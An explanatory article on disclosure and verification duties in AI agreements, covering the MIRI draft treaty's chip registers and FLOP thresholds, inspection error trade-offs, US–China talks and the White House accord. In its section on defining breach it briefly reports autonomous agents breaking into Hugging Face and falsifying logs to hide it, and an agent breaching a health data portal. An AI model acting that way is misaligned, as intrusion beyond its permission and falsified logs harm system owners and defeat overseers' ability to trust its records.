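# Disclosure and verification duties in AI development agreements, and when failing them is a breach

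## What a disclosure duty is and how it can be broken

A disclosure duty is an obligation on one party to an agreement to tell the others certain facts about itself. In agreements to limit or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI), these facts are mostly about computing: how many specialised chips a state or company owns, where they are, which models it trains on them and what those models can do. Earlier arms treaties imposed similar duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose signatories gave one another inventories of their capital ships. It also cites the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations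 of their strategic arms. Between states, disclosure duties for AI still exist mainly in drafts and research proposals, and no court or council seems to have ruled on a breach of one.

### Why the parties need disclosure

Each party to such an agreement knows its own chips and models well but has only partial knowledge of the other's. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 high-end chips is hard to hide, because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that finding a data centre also reveals little about what its chips are doing. Testing a rival's public products helps only a little, since a state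 or company need not release the system that most worries the other party.

The gap matters because a state that held back while its rival did not would weaken its own AI industry and, Baker and colleagues note, might still suffer the accident or attack it had held back to prevent. So it wants evidence that the other side is holding back too, and a declaration gives it a definite claim to test. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would start by having each side report an inventory of its chips. Inspectors would count the chips and then track them. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many sites.

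None of these papers would accept the inventory without verification. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, accepts self-reporting as a starting point but says it cannot replace outside checks.

### Units and terms

Floating-point operations (FLOP) are the arithmetic steps in a computation, and they are used to measure the size of a training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. Scher and colleagues count the operations in the number format the developer used, or use the 16-bit equivalent if that count is higher, so that developers cannot lower the count by changing the format.

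The H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A party can use it to add up the capacity of chips of different makes and ages.

Time connects the two. If a cluster has N chips, each capable of r operations a second, and the software keeps them working at a fraction u of that peak, then a run of C operations takes

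t = C / (N × r × u)

seconds. Scher and colleagues work this out for 16 H100s running at half their peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit. Such a cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the same pace, 10^25 FLOP would take some twenty years. That is one reason why their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents alone: the owner of one cannot get very far.

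A *declaration* is a party's formal statement of the chips, training runs, capabilities or incidents that it must disclose. *Verification* means checking whether the declaration is correct and complete, by inspection, measurement, testing or intelligence. Baker and colleagues took the pairing of "correct" and "complete" from the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For two decades those inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared. In 1991 they uncovered a hidden programme in Iraq and learned that they also had to check whether declarations were complete.

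*Breakout time* is the time a party would need to complete a forbidden activity once it stopped complying. Its importance depends on how long the other side needs to notice and respond. Nuclear inspectors use a similar measure. In its safeguards glossary (2022 edition), the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into the metal parts of a bomb: seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The agency has used these figures to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a loss. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

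The consequences of failing to disclose depend on the kind of promise. A treaty binds states under international law, and a state that joins one must make its companies comply, usually by statute, as the US Congress did for chemical weapons in 1998. A contract binds those who sign it, such as a laboratory and a cloud provider, and a court or arbitrator can enforce it. A voluntary pledge creates no legal obligation in itself, so a company that breaks one mostly risks its reputation. Leaving the same chips off a list can therefore breach international law, breach a contract or only damage the company's reputation. Even under a treaty, a separate legal test determines whether the omission is a *material breach*, meaning one serious enough to let the other side suspend or end the agreement.

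### An invented example: States A and B

Suppose two states, A and B, have signed a treaty on AI development. Each state has one million H100-equivalents, including chips owned by companies on its territory. Every 90 days, each must file a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type and number of the chips. Each must also report any training run above 10^25 FLOP before it starts, so the treaty forbids unreported runs of that size.

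The 16-chip threshold and the 90-day interval come from Scher and colleagues' draft, but the 10^25 threshold does not. Their draft is much stricter. A developer would need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could not lawfully exceed 10^24 FLOP unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception.

A disclosure duty is separate from the limits it helps enforce. If A and B had also banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, A could break that limit and still keep its disclosure duty by announcing such a run in advance and then carrying it out. Baker and colleagues call this kind of declaration honest but non-compliant. If A instead left a cluster of 5,000 chips off its register and used it only to forecast the weather, it would break the disclosure duty but no limit.

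Omitting the weather cluster matters because B cannot learn that the chips forecast the weather until it knows that they exist. Nuclear practice supports treating the omission as a violation in its own right. The IAEA's glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, which a state can commit without building a bomb. The glossary also counts material as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it. By that standard, A may omit a cluster of exactly 16 H100-equivalents.

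### Four defects in a declaration

An **omission** is usually the hardest defect to find, since inspectors have no entry to check. Baker and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A may leave a whole cluster off its register, or it may register the cluster but not declare a large training run on it. To find an unregistered cluster, B must search A's territory and trace chip sales. For an undeclared run at a known site, B can add up the work A has declared there and check whether the chips had time left for another run. A could also try to make an omission lawful by splitting a large cluster into groups of 16, but Scher and colleagues' draft expressly forbids this.

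**Something is wrong.** The entry exists but is false. It might give the wrong address, the wrong type of chip, or 40,000 chips where there are 50,000. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes a nuclear operator overstating what it shipped out, understating what it received, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Most of these have plain counterparts for chips. A might report working chips as scrapped, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. Wrong entries overlap with missing ones, since an entry of 40,000 for a site with 50,000 also leaves 10,000 chips undeclared, which is the more useful description for B.

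**A disclosure can be late.** How much a delay matters depends on what the other side could have done with the information. If A files its register a week late and nothing has changed since the last one, B has lost little. Late notice of a training run can matter much more. By the formula above, and with Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed and use, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, so a notice that arrives two days after the start reaches B after the run has ended. A could also install a new cluster the day after filing and not have to tell B for almost 90 days. That delay would be a gap in the treaty, not a defect in A's disclosure. Scher and colleagues would close most of the gap by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

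**Something is too vague to check.** Suppose A writes that it holds about one million H100-equivalents at various sites in its northern provinces. The statement may be true, complete and on time, but no inspector could check it. The remedy is mostly to specify in the agreement what each declaration must contain. Scher and colleagues' register has to give location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available and the connections between chips, and a report of a planned run has to include the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. An honest state also has a better excuse for this defect than for any other, because it may be vague only to protect other strategic secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a trade-off between transparency and security, in which even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal such secrets.

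### The cause is a separate question

Suppose B finds 4,000 chips that are missing from A's register. B can't tell from the register alone why they were left out. An official may have miscopied a total. The ministry may never have asked the owners of smaller data centres what they had, which is negligence because a competent ministry would have found the chips, even though nobody meant to hide them. Or A may have kept them off the list on purpose.

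Honest discrepancies are normal in any large inventory. Nuclear plants that process material in bulk regularly find a difference between the quantity in their books and the quantity they measure, which inspectors call "material unaccounted for". The IAEA warns that a state might hide a theft in this difference by taking no more than measurement error could explain. Chips are easier to count than powders and liquids, so A would have less room to hide missing hardware this way. Estimates of how much computing the chips have done are rougher, so a discrepancy in those could more easily be either an honest error or concealment.

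What a state does after discovering a violation is some evidence of what caused it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that discovers an oversized training run on its territory must report it and halt it. A state that does so promptly is at least acting as an honest state would. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar inference about whether a government was involved in a company's violation. The host government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so if it fails to report one, it may be complicit.

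It seems sensible to establish the defect first and argue about the cause afterwards. Four thousand undeclared chips can train the same models whether the omission was accidental or deliberate, and B can prove facts about chips more easily than facts about intentions. IAEA analysts similarly map the technical routes by which a state could acquire weapons material without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. Intentions matter more when deciding how to respond to the defect.

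### Missed violations and false alarms

B can err by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm when none occurred. Baker and colleagues assessed every verification method in their paper for both errors. With a given set of evidence, B can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely.

Suppose, for example, that A declares 100,000 chips at one site. B's inspectors cannot count the chips, so they estimate the number from power meters. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true number, with a standard deviation of 2,000 chips. B must decide how far an estimate may exceed the declared number before B raises an alarm.

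| Excess that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if A is honest | Chance of a miss if A hides 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips | 16% | 7% |
| 3,000 chips | 7% | 16% |
| 4,000 chips | 2% | 31% |

As B moves down the table, it becomes less likely to accuse an honest A but also less likely to catch a dishonest one. No choice of line avoids this trade-off, because an honest site with an unlucky reading and a dishonest site with a lucky one can produce the same estimate. Better evidence can reduce both errors. If the inspectors halve the scatter to 1,000 chips and draw the line at 2,500, the chance of accusing an honest A and the chance of missing a dishonest one both fall below 1%.

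Small error rates also add up over many checks. If B checks 50 sites four times a year, and the errors are independent, the strictest line in the table produces about 32 false alarms a year even when A is honest. The most lenient produces four or five. B would have to follow up each one. Baker and colleagues' options range from asking for clarification to shutting down the suspect clusters, which they expect to be very costly. A state that faced 32 baseless accusations a year would probably start to doubt that it should have signed the agreement. Missed violations are rarer, but one may be far worse than a false alarm if A uses the time to break out.

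How B should weigh the two depends on how large an omission has to be before it is dangerous, which must be calculated separately. B cannot be certain either way. The IAEA says it cannot offer absolute assurance, so it aims for credible assurance. Its glossary's example of an inspection task is a check with a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect.

Even these odds somewhat overstate B's chance of detecting cheating, because they describe a single method at a single known site. A state that wants to cheat will look for the route where it is least likely to be caught, and Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspection system is roughly as good as its weakest part. B could have perfect meters at every site on A's register and still have no way to find a cluster that A left off it.

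## What current agreements require states and companies to disclose

As of December 2026, no agreement in force seems to require a state or company to tell its rivals how many AI chips it has or what it is training on them. Under looser arrangements, the United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up a line for reporting incidents, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Some information will be shared as a result, but often not with the party that most needs it. Almost none of these promises include a rule for what happens if someone withholds information.

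In September 2026 the American government began using the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI. The two terms mean the same thing in the documents below.

### The United States and China

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Officials met again on the weekend before Xi Jinping's September summit with Donald Trump in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel at those meetings (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

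Each side issued its own statement after the summit. The White House fact sheet, quoted by Berkowitz, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "Super Intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, but this does not establish that Beijing agreed to use it.

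The difference matters a little, because what a promise to report "SI incidents" covers depends on what counts as SI. The US government had not settled on a definition either. Four days after the fact sheet, Trump signed an order giving officials 60 days to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

More seriously, neither government seems to have promised to report anything specific. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel is also only a means of sending messages. In the invented treaty between States A and B, A breaks its duty if it files no register. But if a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital and China never used the channel, it is hard to see which promise China would have broken.

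Each government also has to hear about an incident before it can report one. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

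Bessent described the plans again in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would disclose methods, so China could explain in detail how it tests models without naming any it had tested or giving any results. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working.

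Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the Dialogue held the round that the White House had promised for that month. At the meeting, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

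China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi set up after their May summit, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There seems to have been no similar announcement about the AI Dialogue.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders at the Shenzhen meeting had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the meeting's most definite result, but it rests on his word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two different ways in the same interview. At one point he said humans would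 take part in "any military decisions"; at another, he said no "major military operation" should start without one. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has to tell the other how its weapons make decisions, so the agreed limit has no disclosure duty to support it.

The two governments have not announced an exchange of information about chips, which A and B would list first. Washington learns something about Chinese hardware from its export controls, because Chinese buyers need a licence for Nvidia's H200. But Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, and American licensing records do not cover chips made in China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. A state that expects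 its rival to use a chip inventory to draft the next export rule has little reason to volunteer one.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have produced nearly as much as the relationship allows, VOA reported. Other experts VOA interviewed set a low standard for success in November, which a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would have met.

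### The American government and the companies

The companies' arrangements with Washington go further on paper. President Biden's AI order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that set up a review of "covered frontier models" before release, in which developers take part voluntarily, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

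Officials and the leading companies met at the White House in early August to clarify how the government would treat such models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not make the resulting framework public and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. The pre-release review seems to be the only 2026 arrangement designed to give a government information from companies about unreleased models. But outsiders do not know what a complete submission would contain. If a laboratory left out its worst test result, neither its competitors nor the Chinese government could tell whether it had broken the rules.

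The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI. It is one page long, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and contains four commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them at length.

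First, each company will monitor the capabilities of its models and their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess them. Last, an independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the teams and the auditors and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

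The Accord therefore creates a disclosure duty, but only to a company's own board. The signatories hope to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, but none of the four commitments requires a company to share the auditor's findings with the public, the government, the other signatories or anyone else outside the company.

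The phrase "as intended" is a second weakness. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are operating as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer builds a filter to block only 60% of dangerous biology questions, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. Business Standard observes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The four commitments also leave open how much of a laboratory the auditor may see.

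Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance services, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she asks who audits the auditors. Her firm would presumably gain from stricter rules on who may do these audits, but the question is fair when each company chooses its own auditor.

On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

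- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It is also to announce a process for putting its internal controls into effect.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board is to meet and review the company's compliance with the Accord.

The companies "committed" to the standards, but they say only that they "will aim to" hold the board meetings. The announcement due on 31 December appears to be the only item addressed to people outside the company, and it concerns a process, so a company could make it without disclosing any test results. An auditor could also start work on 31 December and then wait a month for the standards to measure the company against. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their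 own.

The published terms do not specify what happens if a company misses a date. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The board committee will review compliance, so only a company's own directors have the assigned task of deciding whether it has kept its commitments. A regulator might still treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers.

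The Accord's signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump announced the government's new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and according to Crowell & Moring it is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. That would be about 1 February, a day after the Accord's last deadline, so the Force would have almost no record of compliance to draw on if it wanted to recommend a law.

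### Between the companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the leading developers coordinate the pace of their work. Other executives endorsed the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, although he later called the Accord a "significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal reproduces. No pacing agreement seems to have followed, so none requires the companies to disclose anything to each other.

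Antitrust law is an obstacle to competitors agreeing to slow AI development because customers would get less of the product than they otherwise would, as they do under a cartel. The companies would probably want a waiver before signing, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, objected to granting one.

Disclosure makes the legal problem harder. To check that a rival was keeping to an agreed pace, a company would want to see its chip counts, training schedule and planned release dates. Members of an ordinary cartel would want much the same information to check on each other. The companies could instead send their declarations to an outside body that told the others only whether each had stayed within the limit. This would give a cartel less useful information, but it would not make the agreement to slow down lawful.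 The regular meetings that the Accord's signatories have promised should be less of a problem, because their stated purpose is to set safety standards and best practices, with no mention of pace.

A private contract can require more. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most valuable work. Reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights under the contract, so Microsoft had good reason not to leave the judgement to OpenAI. The companies may have renegotiated the term since then.

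The panel would in any case be an incomplete model for a pacing agreement. Its role began only when OpenAI claimed to have reached the threshold, so it could reject a false claim but could not catch a laboratory that reached the threshold and kept quiet. Under such an agreement, concealment would be more dangerous than a false claim, because developers would have a reason to understate what their models can do.

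### Which arrangements define a breach

A recent incident suggests how little these promises would require anyone to report. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

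Suppose the next such group of agents gets into a hospital network in Shanghai. Under the Accord, the developer's internal team should notice and fix the fault, and the board committee should hear about it, but the developer has not promised to tell Washington. If Washington finds out anyway, it can use the incident channel to warn Beijing, but it has published no rule requiring it to. The hospital could therefore get no warning even if everyone kept every promise described above, and China would have no breach to complain of.

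The contract is the exception, because its parties do not need to define breach. A court will generally treat failure to perform any term as a breach and then assess how serious it was.

| Arrangement | Who discloses what, and to whom | Who checks | Definition of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Each government may report incidents, of no stated kind, to the other | Nobody | None published |
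| US–China Dialogue | The governments plan to exchange testing practices | Nobody | None published |
| Understanding on military AI | Nothing | Nobody | None; no written text |
| American pre-release review | Developers submit models to the government | The government | Unknown; the framework is private |
| White House Accord | Internal teams and auditors report to each company's board | An auditor that the company hires | None |
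| Coordinated pacing | Nothing yet; a proposal only | Nobody | None |
| Microsoft–OpenAI AGI term (2025) | OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI | A panel of experts | Contract law supplies one |

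## Choosing what must be disclosed

A binding agreement on AI would have to list what each party must disclose. The main candidates are the chips a party owns, the training runs it carries out, what its models can do, and incidents in which a model did something harmful or unexpected. A duty that reveals little is easy to accept but may not reassure the other side, and disclosing enough to reassure them may give away the technology the parties are competing over.

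### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. The draft starts from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards such a system until researchers know how to build one safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

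The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto the decisions of its Coalition Technical Body. All parties, including these two, would send their declarations to that body. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They also say its numbers are best guesses, which they kept to make the text more concrete.

Most of the disclosure rules are in three articles. Article II defines the terms, Article IV covers training and Article V covers chips. Article II also requires the parties to assume that a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, which the treaty exists to prevent. A laboratory that exceeded the limits by mistake would therefore start under that suspicion.

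### Chips

Under Article V each party must file its first register of clusters within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, and update it at least every 90 days. Chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Three servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in the same building. The bandwidth threshold is higher than an ordinary internet connection provides, so hobbyists in different houses should not form a cluster by accident.

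The technical body must also approve any move of AI chips, and it can use the 14 days' notice to decide. In an emergency, the party may move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. This exception is sensible, but B would want to know how often A used it.

A rival can learn from the register how much computing power a party has and where it is. The location is probably more sensitive, because less is already known about it and a rival could use it to choose targets. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that the parties could more easily disable chips gathered at known sites, but A's generals might see this as a vulnerability.

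A register compiled honestly can easily be incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A government can do better than outside researchers because it can demand sales records, but smugglers do not keep honest records. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. Chinese officials would have to find these chips before registering them, and registering them would show Washington where its export controls had failed.

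There is also a problem with the deadline. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set out how quickly they expect authorities to find and register clusters of different sizes:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Expected registration |
|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 |
| Above 100 | Day 100 |
| Above 16 | Year 2 |

Article V requires the register to include all clusters by day 120. A state that kept exactly to this timetable would therefore file an incomplete first register, and probably several incomplete updates. These would omit many clusters but relatively few chips, because most chips are in large facilities. Still, A and B would each have a valid complaint against the other from day 120, which would make it harder for either to tell an ordinary delay from the start of something worse.

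Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative, with the largest data centres due first, but they worry that this would give states more time to hide chips. Staging seems better to me than a deadline that honest states are likely to miss.

### The dispute over the 16-chip line

Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 chips largely because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is impractically long. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to have to register.

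One critic of the draft thought the threshold of 16 H100s too low. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Running at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match one, and they would also lack the memory for a frontier training run. Because the largest runs so far have not caused a catastrophe, the critic would accept unmonitored clusters of up to 64 chips, which would need about 50 years to match one of those runs even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

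The drafters replied that their limit is 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that this explains most of the disagreement. They would also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the training times. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether the training limit should be that low. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, the critic's tenfold allowance would last about two years. The draft would restrict the research behind this trend, so a 64-chip threshold is safer if the restriction works. Someone who accepts today's largest training runs and only wants to stop bigger ones has little reason to require registration of a 17-chip cluster.

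Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters from 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. Both would license training runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI limit.

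A separate objection is that states cannot enforce such a low threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still detect most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, though they note that this figure rests on a single analysis. But 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling units, and they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. If the authorities took two years to find such a cluster, its owner could complete six such runs.

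Raising the line to 100 chips would make an honest register easier to complete, but it would also let every owner of 100 chips break the ban without being noticed. The chip line and the FLOP threshold therefore have to be raised or lowered together. A 100-chip line would be less risky for A and B, because their reporting threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster of that size would need more than three years to reach.

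### Training runs

Under Article IV, before starting any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a party must report the run, along with its code, data and estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model.

The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would forbid runs as large as some that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. For models that predate the treaty, they would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP, since many people already have copies that no government could recall.

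Article IV does not set a notice period in days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, but the approval rule makes a fixed notice period less necessary.

A party could leave data out of its report, understate the FLOP or change the code partway through a run without telling anyone. It might also split its training into small runs. Article IV lets developers carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, and neither it nor Article II specifies whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they are not, A could train a model in 100 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP and use almost 10^24 FLOP in total without filing a report. Monitors at a registered site would probably notice, but B might struggle to show that A had broken its duty to report. Adding a sentence to the agreement that counts all training of the same model toward the threshold would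 close this gap.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that does not specify a number. National AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Developers could train above it only if the institutes were satisfied with the risks.

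This would let the rules keep up with better algorithms. But a state cannot breach a threshold until it is set, and the American and Chinese institutes might not agree on one. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

Their treaty would also require cloud companies to report how much computing each customer uses. These reports would be a useful second source, because a cloud company usually has less reason than its customer to hide a training run. They would help much less with a developer that trains in its own data centres.

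### Why declaring use exposes more than declaring ownership

If B learns how A trains its models, it can copy the method and skip the experiments that A paid for. Learning that A has a million chips helps B less, because B still has to buy its own. Baker and colleagues single out models, data and code as the information that verification most needs to protect. A chip register contains none of these, but a training report under Article IV contains the code and the data, and the technical body can ask for the model as well.

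Even if A declared only the site, the start date and the total FLOP, B would learn roughly how large A's next model was and could guess when to expect it. After a year of such reports, B might also see which of A's experiments had gone well, because A would have repeated them at a larger scale.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the damage from disclosure by having officials examine data under supervision, logging their access, and barring inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building. But Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. It is hard to see how the body could obey that rule and also keep an American laboratory's code from Beijing. Perhaps code that officials read on site without copying would not count as information received, but the text should settle this before any laboratory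 has to rely on that reading.

Disclosing a developer's code should expose fewer valuable secrets under the full MIRI treaty than under an agreement that only slowed development. The treaty would restrict new research and confine larger training runs to approved techniques. Laboratories that had only agreed to slow down would still be competing, and their newest methods would be worth stealing. Training data is sensitive in either case, since it can include medical records or classified material.

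Baker and colleagues would prefer parties to make declarations using technology that keeps the underlying information confidential. In principle, A could then prove that a run stayed within the limit without showing B the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that cryptographic proofs of this kind and other privacy-preserving checks are not yet reliable enough for governments to depend on. Until they are, negotiators who want more assurance will have to accept less secrecy.

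### Capabilities

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but they use training computation, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Their main text contains no general duty to declare capabilities, but Article XIII allows the technical body to test models that developers train under the treaty and to give the parties a summary of the results.

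Scher and colleagues do include a duty to disclose capabilities, in an appendix that sketches one hypothetical route towards the treaty. The United States and China would exchange confidential disclosures every year about their "high-consequence AI systems". The disclosures would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not the algorithms or the trained model itself.

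"Capabilities" would be the hardest item on that list to enforce. A chip count has a correct answer on a given date, which two competent inspectors should both reach, and it doesn't change when the owner learns to use the chips better. A capability test result depends on how the tester phrases the questions, what tools the model may use and how hard the tester tries. New prompting methods can also make an old model perform much better, so A's declaration could be accurate in January and wrong by June even if nobody had changed the model. The treaty would have to specify whether A must then correct the declaration, and whether A is at fault for not having found the ability sooner.

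The meaning of a test result is also unclear. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti would prefer conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with the model's help, but such a trial would be much harder to write into a routine reporting duty. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified score doesn't show whether the rule that uses it addresses the real danger.

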